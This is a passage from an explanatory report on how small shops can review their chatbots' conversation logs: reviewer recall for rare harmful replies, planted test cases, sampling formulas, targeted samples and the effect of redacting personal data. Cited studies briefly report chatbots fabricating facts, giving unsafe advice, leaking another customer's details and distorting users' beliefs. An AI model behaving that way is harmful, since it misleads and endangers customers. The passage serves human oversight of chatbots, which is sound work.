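But people read a transcript in order, unlike a picture, so a harmful reply is hard to overlook unless the reader skips part of the conversation. Many misses in log review will be errors that the reader saw and believed, and looking longer at those won't help without something to check them against. The shop's rate of 0.1% is also only a hundredth of the rate in Peltier and Becker's experiment and a tenth of the rate in the mammography study. Nobody has shown how much further recall falls at that prevalence when people review text.

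*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect when 226 people sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. When one type heavily outnumbered the other, people became less accurate on the common type, and the low-prevalence effect was not the better explanation. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves when the same answer kept coming up. An owner who is sure that the bot must be getting something wrong might likewise start to flag good replies. But the galaxy task is less like log review than mammography is, because participants had to put every image into one of two categories and neither was a danger to look out for.

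A study of programmers comes closer in one respect, because they were reading AI-written text as part of real work. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on public software projects between January and July 2025. On average, the reviewers approved 30.5% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second half. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, approval rose from 28% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 43% in the latest tenth.

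That may mean the reviewers became less careful. But AI coding agents also improved quickly during those months, and reviewers may have learned which submissions were safe to accept. Yu and colleagues found no decline in how specific or constructive the reviewers' comments were, though carelessness might have caused one, and more than a quarter of the reviewers became less approving. The study shows that people's standards can shift as they review more AI output, but it didn't measure how many defects got through, so it doesn't show that reviewers catch less. An owner could watch for the same shift by counting the conversations they flag each month, though a falling number might mean that the bot has improved.

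### Planting known cases

If reviewers miss harmful replies because they are rare, one response is to add test examples so that reviewers see them more often. In many countries, airport security software adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was a test. A shop could do something similar by having one employee add harmful replies to a few old conversations and mix these in with the ones that another employee will read.

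Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students looking for letters. In their last experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets that participants found from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When participants looked for two letters and the researchers planted only one, they got no better at finding the other. Planted targets helped even when participants weren't told whether they had found them, but those who received this feedback did better overall.

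An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) simulated breast screening with students to compare two uses of the same reading time. Either two people read every image, or one person read each image and the time saved went on extra images that always contained a target. With realistic-looking tumours, adding these images increased hits but nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%. The students had become readier to report a tumour but no better at telling tumours from background, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

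The two results are compatible. Becker and colleagues used targets that were unmistakable once seen, and compared planting with ordinary reading by one person. Chen and Howe used ambiguous tumours and compared planting with double reading. Harmful replies are often ambiguous too, so a shop should expect planted cases to produce more false alarms along with more finds. That may be a good trade for a shop, because checking a false alarm against the returns policy takes the owner a minute, while one in breast screening can send a healthy woman for more tests.

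The planted conversations would have to cover each kind of error that matters, including wrong prices, false promises and unsafe advice, because practice at spotting one kind may not help reviewers spot the others. Both experiments also used a far higher share of planted items than a shop would. In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, one image in four was planted, and in Chen and Howe's, the planted images brought overall prevalence to 44%. Five planted conversations among 100 real ones might have a much smaller effect.

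Planting known errors among the conversations also lets a business estimate what share of errors an employee catches, which it can't do from ordinary review. If the employee finds 14 of 20 planted errors, they catch about 70% of errors of that kind, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

### Other ways to help the reader

Short sessions are sensible, but little evidence supports them. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy fell after about 30 judgements in a row, but their 1,054 participants made only 2,318 judgements, or about two each, so very few people can have reached 30. The radiologists in the mammography study read 100 scans in about three hours and missed fewer cancers than in their normal work, which suggests that a long session does less damage when there is something to find. Slowing people down doesn't seem to help, as Peltier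 and Becker list forced delays among the remedies that failed.

The wording of the task may matter more. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people picked the item that looked most like a target instead of deciding whether a target was present. Airport screeners would have to open every bag to work this way, but an owner could easily pick the most doubtful reply in each batch of 20 conversations and look it up. The effect returned when other researchers also asked people whether the item they had picked was really a target, so the owner should check the reply against the price list rather than rely on instinct.

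A written checklist could work in a similar way, by replacing "is anything wrong here?" with narrower questions about prices, deadlines, promises and health advice. It would at least give the reader a standard, which most small firms lack. But checklists have limits. The raters in Aroyo and colleagues' experiment answered questions about specific harms and still disagreed with the expert, and the three psychiatrists disagreed while using the same guide.

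A second reader helps only if the two readers miss different things. If each recognised 60% of harmful replies independently, together they would catch 84%. In practice, people tend to miss the same ones. Experiments with pairs of searchers have produced mixed results, and Chen and Howe note that in one, the second person usually missed what the first had missed. In the crowd of 104 raters, adding more laypeople didn't bring the verdict into line with the expert's. A shop would probably gain more from a second reader with different knowledge. For the health-food shop, an hour with a pharmacist every few months would be more useful than another sales assistant reading every week.

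AI can also point the reader to suspicious passages. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this at Google, where human raters check user content against more than 20 policies. When a language model highlighted relevant passages, the raters' precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. The raters were paid and had written policies, and the highlights were for breaches of those policies. A tool can't highlight a wrong price in a shop's chatbot replies without access to the shop's price list.

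Thomas and colleagues themselves warn that the reader may start agreeing with the tool. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that AI suggestions pulled crowdworkers' labels towards the AI's view on a deliberately ambiguous task. People with specialist knowledge might resist better, but the study didn't include them. Showing how confident the AI is doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment described in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, it adjusted people's trust without making their decisions more accurate. An owner can reduce the risk by reading at least some conversations before looking at what the tool flagged.

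### A range for reader recall

Bad replies were common in the experiments on judgement, so the figures should be lowered to reflect how rare such replies are in practice. In the mammography study, readers found 70% of cancers in routine work and 88% when cancers were common, a ratio of about four-fifths. In Peltier and Becker's study, scores fell to about seven-tenths of their level when targets were common. Multiplying by 0.7 to 0.8 is a crude adjustment because the ratios come from studies of images, but making no adjustment would be worse.

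The ranges below apply to a single non-specialist who opens a conversation containing a harmful reply and reads it with ordinary care.

| Kind of harm | Likely recall | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open abuse or encouragement of self-harm | 65–95% | Judgement. The top of the range assumes that such replies stand out even to someone skimming |
| Subtler bias or unsuitable content | 30–40% | Aroyo and colleagues' 40–50%, discounted |
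| Wrong price, policy or promise, read by the owner | 40–75% | Judgement. Assumes that an attentive owner would recognise 60–95%, then discounted |
| Wrong medical advice | 10–45% | The 13% and 58% from the two medical experiments, discounted |
| Wrong legal advice | Perhaps similar to medical | No measurement of whether laypeople notice legal errors |
| Patterns across many conversations | Close to zero | Each conversation may look acceptable on its own |

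Four of the six rows rest on no direct measurement, and none of the ranges is a confidence interval. Real logs contain far fewer harmful replies than any of the experiments did, which could put recall below these ranges. Recall could be higher if this low-prevalence effect is weaker in text than in images. In the third row, an employee who doesn't know the current prices belongs at or below the bottom of the range, and an owner who checks every figure against the price list may exceed the top.

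For a shop whose bot mainly answers questions about orders and returns, a reasonable working estimate is that the reviewer will spot 50% of harmful replies, though anything from 25% to 75% is plausible. A shop whose bot gives health advice should assume that its reviewer will miss most of the dangerous errors.

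## How many conversations must be read, and which ones?

The examples in this section assume that the owner recognises 60% of the harmful replies they read. This is slightly above the working estimate of 50%, but within the range for an owner who knows the shop's prices and policies. As before, the invented shop has 2,000 conversations a month, two of them harmful, and its owner reads 100.

### The chance of catching at least one

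Call the prevalence p, the reader's recall r and the number of conversations read n. A conversation picked at random is harmful with probability p, and the reader recognises the harm with probability r, so each conversation read has a chance pr of producing a catch and a chance 1 − pr of producing nothing. The chance that all n produce nothing is (1 − pr)^n. That gives:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − pr)^n

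Vets use the same reasoning to decide how many animals to test for a disease, with the test's sensitivity in place of the reader's recall. Stevenson (2021) reviews the methods in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*. *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017* gives an example in which a country needed 383 samples to have a 95% chance of detecting a tapeworm if 1% of animals carried it, using a test that picked up 78% of infections. The formula above also gives 383. For the shop, with a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 60%, it gives about 5,000 conversations, which is everything the chatbot handles in two and a half months.

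The formula assumes that the sample is a tiny part of a very large pool. In a small shop it can go wrong. A perfect reader who read all 2,000 conversations would certainly find both harmful ones, but the formula puts the chance at 86%. It is better to start from the harmful conversations. If there are H of them among N conversations, each has a chance n/N of being in the sample and a chance r of being recognised there, so:

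chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − r × n/N)^H

| Conversations read, out of 2,000 | Perfect reader | Reader with 60% recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 44% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 84% |

Over twelve months of reading 100 conversations, the owner with 60% recall has about a 52% chance of catching at least one harmful reply. But on average the owner will catch only 0.7 of the year's 24 harmful conversations, or 3%.

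These figures exclude false alarms. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives the chance that a single test comes back positive, rightly or wrongly, as pr + (1 − p)f, where f is the false-positive rate. If f is 1%, the owner has about a 66% chance of flagging something in 100 conversations, and the flag will nearly always be a false alarm.

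No shop knows in advance how common problems are in its chatbot's conversations, and the 0.1% used here is invented. The nearest measurements come from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which used automated graders to measure misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 replies, the graders found 322 with fabricated facts, 63 with harassment and 3.7 with unsafe help concerning self-harm.

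If a shop's bot had the same rates and gave three replies per conversation, an owner reading 100 conversations a month would see about one fabricated fact a month and one unsafe reply about self-harm every seven and a half years. Shop customers ask different things, so the real rates could be much lower, though they could be higher for the errors that matter most to a shop. Williams and colleagues counted a fact as fabricated only when the model's reasoning indicated that it wasn't true, so their count would leave out an old price that the bot treated as current.

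### How long the reading takes

People silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to a review of 190 studies, *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024). *CID-GraphRAG* (2025) used 268 real customer-service conversations between drivers and human staff, which averaged 5.9 turns and 22 words per message. If each turn is one message, an average conversation has about 130 words and takes about 33 seconds to read. A chatbot's replies may well be longer than the staff's.

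Checking a conversation takes longer than reading it. *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025), part of a guide to testing AI products, suggests that one person who knows the customers can review 20 to 50 outputs in half an hour, or 36 to 90 seconds each. At that pace, 100 conversations take between one hour and two and a half. To have an even chance of catching one of its two harmful conversations, the shop would have to check about 980 conversations a month, which would take 10 to 24 hours.

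### What a clean sample rules out

Most months, the owner will read 100 conversations and find no problems, but some of the chatbot's conversations could still be bad. The usual upper limit on that share, p, is the highest value at which the owner would still find nothing at least 5% of the time. If the owner reads n conversations and spots each bad one with probability r, solving (1 − pr)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/(nr). For a reader who spots every bad conversation, the limit is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

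If a reader who catches every harmful conversation reads 100 conversations and finds none, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of all conversations are harmful. For a reader who catches only 60% of harmful conversations, the limit is 5%, so there could still be as many as 100 harmful conversations a month. Finding none in 1,200 conversations over a year lowers that reader's limit to about 0.4%, or eight a month, but only if the bot, its documents and the customers' questions stayed much the same all year.

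Finding one harmful reply doesn't reveal much about the rate either. One in 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4%, even if the reader makes no mistakes. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* warns animal-health authorities that a positive test doesn't show that prevalence is above the chosen threshold, although they can conclude that it is below if every test is negative. An owner who finds one bad refund promise should fix it without concluding that the bot has got worse.

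### Measuring harm and finding it

A business needs to read a random sample of its chatbot's conversations to estimate how often harm occurs, so that the sample resembles the whole. If it is looking for faults to fix, it should instead read the conversations where faults are most likely.

A shop can't precisely estimate how often its chatbot's conversations are harmful. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, describes how Google measures the share of YouTube videos that break its rules, and says that keeping the relative error to 20% or less takes roughly 100 confirmed violations. At the shop's prevalence, a perfect reader would need to read about 100,000 conversations, more than four years' worth, to find 100 harmful ones. A reader who catches only 60% of harmful conversations would need to read more, and would still underestimate the rate by 40% unless they corrected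 for the misses.

Reading randomly chosen conversations can help a shop rule out a very high failure rate and find problems that nobody thought to look for. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, advise including some in every batch to find these unexpected problems. They also note that a small random batch can miss rare cases, as the figures above show.

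Husain and Shankar's *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026) recommends reading at least 100 varied conversations, then continuing until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. This works for common faults but can miss rare ones. A fault that affects 3% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing in a random sample of 100, while one that affects 0.1% has only about a 10% chance. Reviewers are therefore likely to think they have read enough long before they see the rare harms.

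### What each targeted sample misses

A targeted sample can find more harmful replies per hour, but each way of choosing it has a blind spot.

| Sample | What it tends to find | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints | Broken promises, refused refunds | Errors that the customer never discovered |
| Thumbs-down ratings | Rude or useless replies | Customers who don't rate, or who liked a wrong answer |
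| Long or abandoned chats | Misunderstandings, repeated answers | Short, confident errors |
| Risky topics | Known dangers, such as refunds or health advice | Harm on a topic that nobody listed |
| The first days after a change | New faults in the model, instructions or documents | Older faults, and answers that go out of date while the bot stays the same |

Ratings are scarce as well as selective. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google programmers using an AI coding assistant and found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in only about 2% of conversations. At that rate, the shop would get about 40 rated conversations a month, counting both favourable and unfavourable ratings.

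The customers' own words were more useful than their ratings. Software that scored the mood of each message found negative feeling in about 7% of turns, while ratings of either kind covered only 0.6%. Human readers agreed with 85% of the negative labels they checked. Conversations with negative feeling lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. A shop could get some of this benefit by sorting its logs by length and searching for phrases such as "that's wrong" or "speak to a person". However, programmers at work may complain more freely to a chatbot than shoppers do.

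Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) described giving up after correcting a chatbot several times and seeing it return to the same misunderstanding. A sample of long or abandoned chats should include people like these. But when they were short of time or the stakes were low, the same participants sometimes passed along the chatbot's answers with hardly any checking, and those conversations would look ordinary in a log.

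Misinformed customers who are satisfied are the hardest to find this way, and may even leave a thumbs-up. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* includes an experiment with hard factual questions. When the AI gave no sources or explanation, people who got a wrong answer were slightly more confident than those who got a right one.

Ratings of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude show a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. When a distortion had actually occurred, ratings were well below average if it affected the user's values or actions, but above average if it affected their beliefs about reality. So people may be least likely to object when a chatbot has convinced them of something false. This comparison is limited because the ratings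 covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better replies.

A shop's success figures have the same weakness. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nubank, the digital bank, measures the share of sessions in which the customer finishes without asking for a person. That makes sense as a measure of workload, but a shop using it would count a customer who leaves happy with the wrong delivery date as a success.

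Sampling by topic avoids relying on the customer's reaction. The owner can list the subjects on which a wrong answer would do real damage, then read a random sample of those conversations, including the pleasant ones. Dividing the logs into groups and sampling randomly within each is called stratified sampling. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling more heavily from groups that are rare but important, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of conversations. They also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts to cover more of them. This works reasonably well for spotting customers who gave up, but it is likely to miss a wrong price quoted in the middle.

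### Correcting a lopsided sample

Suppose 200 of the shop's 2,000 conversations concern refunds, and the owner reads 30 of those and 30 of the other 1,800. If both harmful replies concern refunds, the chance of catching at least one rises from 5.9% to 28%. If neither does, it falls to 3.3%.

The owner's results no longer represent the whole month, because the owner deliberately read a larger share of refund conversations than of others. If the owner finds two harmful conversations among the 100 read, both about refunds, the raw rate of 2% is too high an estimate of prevalence. Liu's method corrects for this by weighting each harmful conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. The owner read one in four refund conversations, so each harmful one counts as four. The corrected estimate is eight harmful conversations in 2,000, or 0.4%. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be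 right on average over many samples, provided that every conversation had some chance of selection and the reader made no mistakes.

The estimate can still be far off in any one month. The owner read one in 36 of the other conversations, so finding a single harmful one among them would add 36 to the estimated number of harmful conversations and raise the rate from 0.4% to 2.2%. The estimate is no more reliable if the owner finds none there. In Liu's simulations with 1,000 items, when a sample had no violations in the low-risk group, the calculated uncertainty was too low by 40% on average.

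YouTube's reviewers receive more of the videos that a classifier scores as likely to break the rules. A shop without a classifier can group conversations by topic instead. Liu shows that the estimate of the violation rate is most precise when the share read from each group is in proportion to the square root of the group's expected violation rate. If refund questions went wrong 25 times as often as other questions, the owner would read five times as large a share of them. Estimating the violation rate and finding faults conflict most clearly here, because an owner who only wanted to find faults would read only refund conversations.

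Liu compromises by mixing the targeted sample with a purely random one, which typically makes up 10% to 50% of the total, in case the expected rates are out of date. In Google's case, the whole method more than tripled the violations found and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%. With a similar gain, a shop might find 0.3 harmful conversations a month instead of 0.1, which is still too few to estimate a rate.

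Unfinished checks can bias the result too. Liu warns that if videos that break the rules take longer to confirm than harmless ones, leaving out the pending cases makes the violation rate look too low. An owner who sets aside a doubtful answer about medication for a pharmacist to check should record it as undecided and come back to it.

### When one fault causes many bad replies

The calculations so far treat harmful replies as unrelated, but many share a cause. If the shop's returns document gives the wrong deadline and 60 customers a month ask about it, all 60 may get the same wrong answer. An owner who reads 100 random conversations then has about an 84% chance of catching at least one of these answers, and correcting the document stops the rest. Random reading is therefore far more likely to find a shared fault than an isolated one, which it has only a 5.9% chance of catching.

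That 84% holds only if the owner has a fresh chance to recognise the error each time it appears. But an owner who also believes the wrong deadline will miss it in every conversation. If the 60% recall means that the owner always recognises 60% of faults and never recognises the rest, the chance of catching this one falls to about 57%, and reading more conversations can't raise it above 60%. The remedy is to check the document against the law or the supplier's terms.

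Clustering also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. Stevenson gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of items taken from each cluster and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike items in the same cluster are. If the owner reads five conversations from each of 20 customers and ρ is 0.2, D is 1.8, and the 100 conversations are worth about 56 independent ones for estimating prevalence. The 0.2 is only an illustration. Stevenson reports typical values of 0 to 0.05 for non-communicable diseases, and nobody seems to have published a value for shop chatbots. Reading 100 conversations from the same Saturday creates a similar problem, because a fault that occurs only on weekdays can't appear in that sample.

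The owner can avoid this by reading every twentieth conversation of the month from a random starting point. Each conversation then has an equal chance of being read, so a customer who had ten conversations is ten times as likely to appear as one who had one. This also gives more weight to errors that reach more customers, which is usually what a business wants. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* describes a similar method, in which Facebook samples views rather than posts, so a post seen a million times counts a million times as much as one seen once.

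Sampling by customer is better for spotting harm that shows only across several conversations, such as the stroke patient's five attempts to book an appointment. It requires an identifier that links each customer's conversations. *RAW* (2026) could not group conversations by user in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot logs, because the collection came without user identifiers or timestamps.

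### How many customers a fault reaches first

Review comes after the harm, so it also matters how many people receive a bad answer before anyone notices. If the owner reads 5% of conversations and recognises 60% of harmful replies, each bad reply has a 3% chance of being caught. On average, about 33 customers will have received the answer by the time the owner first catches it. This number is the same however common the fault is, but the time it takes to reach 33 customers ranges from a little over two weeks for a fault that affects 60 a month to nearly a year and a half for one that affects two a month. Doubling the share of conversations read halves the number of customers affected before the first catch.

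The wait until the next reading session adds to that. Reading 25 conversations a week takes no more time than reading 100 at the end of the month, but it shortens the average conversation's wait for review from about two weeks to three or four days. Weekly reading also lowers the risk that transcripts will be deleted before they are read.

*How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025), from the same guide as Husain and Shankar's advice, recommends a new review after any significant change to the instructions or model, and after incidents or a surge in complaints. A shop should also keep reviewing conversations when nothing has changed. Williams and colleagues found that ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, though updates to the instructions may explain part of that variation.

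### A scheme for two hours a week

The plan below is for the same shop and treats each month as four weeks of 500 conversations. It allows 90 seconds per conversation, so 60 take an hour and a half. The other half hour is for looking things up, writing to customers and correcting documents.

- Read every conversation with a complaint, a thumbs-down or repeated requests for a person, assumed here to be 10 a week.
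- From the remaining conversations on risky topics, assumed to be 50 a week, read 30 at random.
- From the other 440, read every twenty-second one, which makes 20.

The guide's rule of thumb is to review at least 100 fresh conversations every two to four weeks, plus 10 to 20 unusual ones a week in between, so this plan is somewhat more demanding. In the week after a change, the owner could take the last 20 from conversations that took place after the change, and also ask the bot a few common questions.

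The odds depend on where the harmful replies are. These figures again assume two a month and a recall of 60%:

| Where the harmful replies are | Share caught | At least one caught in a month | At least one caught in twelve months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on risky topics | 36% | 59% | Over 99% |
| Half on risky topics, a tenth among complaints and similar signals, the rest elsewhere | 25% | 44% | Over 99% |
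| Spread evenly over all conversations | 7% | 14% | 83% |
| All among the other 440 a week | 3% | 5% | 49% |

Reading 60 random conversations a week would give the results in the third row regardless of where the harm was. The second row seems the most plausible for a shop that has chosen its risky topics sensibly, but no data support that split. Even in this fairly favourable case, the owner would catch one harmful conversation about every two months, after some 16 hours of work. The monthly chance in the second row drops to 20% if recall is 25% instead of 60%, and rises to 53% if recall is 75%.

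To estimate how common harmful conversations are under this plan, the owner would count each confirmed one once if it came from the first group, 1.67 times if it came from the risky topics and 22 times if it came from the remaining, ordinary conversations. If the owner finds no harmful conversations in the ordinary group for a year, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 190 conversations in that group is harmful.

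Many small businesses have far fewer conversations than this shop. One with 60 a week could read them all in the same hour and a half, and would miss only the harmful replies that its reader failed to recognise.

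## What does removing personal details hide from the reviewer?

A reader can also miss a harmful reply because the detail that made it harmful is no longer in the log. Some businesses redact their logs, deleting or masking personal details before anyone reads them. An owner who reads the logs alone may see little point in redacting them, since the owner usually has the customers' names and orders already. Redaction matters more when a weekend assistant, a visiting pharmacist or an online tool reads the logs.

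### How redaction works

The simplest method is pattern matching, in which a program finds and masks text with a recognisable format, such as an email address or a phone number. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that also check the neighbouring words. Its date rule masks a date only when it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", so other dates stay readable. Names have no fixed format. A business that knows whose account it is dealing with can mask that customer's name wherever it appears, but this rule won't find other people's names.

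Named-entity recognition can find names that the business doesn't know in advance. A model trained on labelled text uses the surrounding words to classify "Olivia" as a person or "Mill Lane" as an address. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines this with pattern matching. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free filter that is small enough to run on a laptop and looks for eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, account numbers and dates that identify someone.

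A large language model can also rewrite the whole text. In *Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026), a model running on the company's own computers replaced names, addresses and codes with realistic false ones, so the result reads like an ordinary conversation. But the prompt required the model to replace every number, including dates, so the model could also change the price or returns deadline that the owner needs to check.

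### What the tools miss and what they wrongly remove

In the most relevant test, Albanese and colleagues used more than 10,000 customer-service conversations between people, with invented personal details. Presidio removed 56% of those details, Google's commercial tool 65% and the rewriting model 99%.

Presidio did much better when Yashwant and colleagues tested it on 100 invented résumés, catching every personal detail. Pattern matching plus a search for the known person's name caught 88.9% and missed only the referees' names. But the résumés all had the same layout, and the researchers had given Presidio extra rules for street addresses and postcodes, which it doesn't otherwise recognise in the form they needed. The customer-service test counted both, along with usernames and order numbers. A shop that uses Presidio's default settings should expect a result closer to 56%.

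People also type carelessly in chats, which can cause a tool to miss names. Presidio, for example, can catch the name in "hey Olivia" but miss it in "hey olivia". Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, examined 1,000 sessions that an American tutoring service had already run through Presidio, and found that it had missed names in 159 messages.

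Wrong removals were far more common. Presidio masked something in 4,648 messages, and in 65% of them it masked something that wasn't personal, often a number from a calculation that resembled a phone or driving licence number. The researchers didn't have the original text, so a language model judged each redaction from its context and people checked samples of its work. A shop's chats are also full of numbers. If the tool masks a price or a quantity, it hides the kind of error an owner is best placed to spot.

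Better instructions help a model remove personal details accurately. Zhou and colleagues scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Presidio scored 0.38, and a language model told to expect mathematics scored about 0.8. A shop could similarly tell a model not to remove prices, deadlines and doses.

Results on other kinds of text are mixed. On legal and medical documents, *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that Privacy Filter found 64–67% of personal details, but only about a quarter of what it masked counted as personal. In *REDACT* (2026), a test covering 25 languages, the best detector reached an F1 of 0.636. Pattern rules did worst on the most sensitive details and on those that people hadn't stated word for word.

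Some of these apparent errors are disagreements about what is personal. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) reports that test collections differ on whether the last four digits of a card, or a business's phone number, count as personal. A shop has to decide which details count before it can say whether a tool works.

### One reply in six forms

Suppose Priya Nair, who is 15, contacts the health-food shop's chatbot on 20 May. She wants to return an order, asks where her other parcel is, and asks whether she can take slimming tablets with her heart medicine. The shop accepts returns for 30 days and doesn't sell slimming tablets to anyone under 18. The table shows the bot's reply as a reviewer would read it after each kind of redaction.

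| Form | What the reviewer reads |
| --- | --- |
| Original | Sorry Priya, order 48213 came on 3 May, so it's too late to return it. Your other parcel went to Tom Hughes at 9 Mill Lane. At 15 you can take two slimming tablets a day with your heart medicine. |
| Deletion | Sorry, order came on, so it's too late to return it. Your other parcel went to at. At you can take two slimming tablets a day with your heart medicine. |
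| Typed placeholders | Sorry [NAME], order [ORDER-NUMBER] came on [DATE], so it's too late to return it. Your other parcel went to [NAME] at [ADDRESS]. At [AGE] you can take two slimming tablets a day with your heart medicine. |
| Consistent pseudonyms | Sorry [CUSTOMER-17], order [ORDER-88] came on [DATE], so it's too late to return it. Your other parcel went to [CUSTOMER-52] at [ADDRESS-31]. At [AGE] you can take two slimming tablets a day with your heart medicine. |
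| Realistic substitutes | Sorry Laura, order 73950 came on 8 June, so it's too late to return it. Your other parcel went to Mark Evans at 3 Hill Street. At 24 you can take three slimming tablets a day with your heart medicine. |
| Summary of many conversations | Customers ask about returns, deliveries and how to take supplements. |

The reviewer can still see the unsafe advice about heart medicine in every form except the summary. Abuse would also remain visible, because an insult rarely depends on a name or a date. A stricter tool that also masked health details would hide the fact that the advice is unsafe.

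The wrongly refused return is harder to spot because a reviewer who can't see the date can't know that only 17 days had passed. The bot also gave away another customer's name and address, but typed placeholders make this look like an ordinary delivery update, since [NAME] could be Priya both times. Removing Priya's age also hides that the shop shouldn't have recommended the tablets to her at any dose. Realistic substitutes are worse here because they give her an adult's age, which the reviewer has no reason to doubt.

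| Harm | Deletion | Typed placeholders | Consistent pseudonyms | Realistic substitutes | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Only if common |
| Most dangerous advice | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible, though doses may change | Only if common |
| Wrongly refused return | Hidden | Hidden | Visible if someone looks up the order | Hidden or distorted | Hidden |
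| Another customer's details | Hidden | Unclear | Visible | Visible if the names stay distinct | Hidden |
| A customer who is a child | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Distorted | Hidden |
| Worse answers for some names, ages or areas | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Distorted | Visible only if it compares groups |
| A pattern across one customer's chats | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Usually hidden | Hidden |

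These two tables are based on an invented example, and a real tool would make its own mistakes. A reviewer could still notice poor treatment of customers who write in imperfect English, because most redaction leaves their wording unchanged.

Once names are removed, a reviewer can see that one customer asked about slimming tablets four times in a week only if that customer has the same pseudonym, such as "customer 17", in every conversation. Software that restarts its numbering with each chat can tell people apart within a chat but can't show that one of them has come back. The same person can also get two pseudonyms if their name appears in different forms. The method that Yashwant and colleagues tested gives "Andre Kowalczyk" one number and "Andre" another.

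A shop could keep most of what the reviewer needs by using more informative replacements, such as "delivered 17 days ago" instead of [DATE] and "under 18" instead of [AGE]. It could also replace customers' names with codes. An employee could then read the coded chats, while the owner keeps the list that links codes to customers and looks up any order that seems wrong. Someone would have to protect that list, and privacy law usually still treats such logs as personal data.

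### Experiments before and after redaction

No published experiment appears to measure how many harmful chatbot replies a person finds in the same logs before and after redaction. The closest experiments tested software on other kinds of text.

Classifiers lost little of their ability to detect abuse when personal details were removed. In *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech in posts by frequent Reddit and Twitter users. On one set of Reddit posts, the score was 89.0% before redaction, 90.0% after Presidio deleted personal details and 88.9% after Privacy Filter did. On Twitter, it fell from 91.0% to 87.2% with Presidio and 86.2% with Privacy Filter. The researchers retrained the classifier on the redacted posts each time, which may have helped it adapt.

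Methods that replace words throughout the text did much more damage, and several lowered the Twitter score to about 70%. About 30% of those tweets were hateful, so a program that called every tweet harmless would have scored about the same.

Vulnerability was harder to detect after redaction. In *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 search pregnant women's medical notes for signs that the women lacked stable housing. It found 78.1% of cases in the original notes and 70.4% after software had removed identifying details, so redaction made it miss about a tenth of the cases it would otherwise have caught. About 94% of the cases it flagged were correct either way, so no rise in false alarms would have alerted anyone to the loss. Ralevski and colleagues had expected that removing dates and places might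 change a note's meaning. A short chat with a shop might lose more, because medical notes are written by professionals and often describe a patient's circumstances at length.

How personal details are replaced seems to matter. In *Redakto* (2026), software decided whether cases at the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Redaction made little difference to the results, and it made the least when labels gave the type of each missing detail.

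Albanese and colleagues asked a language model questions about 50 of the customer-service conversations, including whether the customer seemed dissatisfied and who was involved. When realistic substitutes replaced the personal details, 95% of the model's answers matched those it gave for the original text, compared with 57% for a method that deleted unusual words. But before scoring the answers, the researchers turned substitutes back into the real details where necessary, which a reviewer without the key couldn't do.

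### Summaries of many conversations

Another way to protect customers is to show the reviewer only what many conversations have in common. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this, and later work has built on it.

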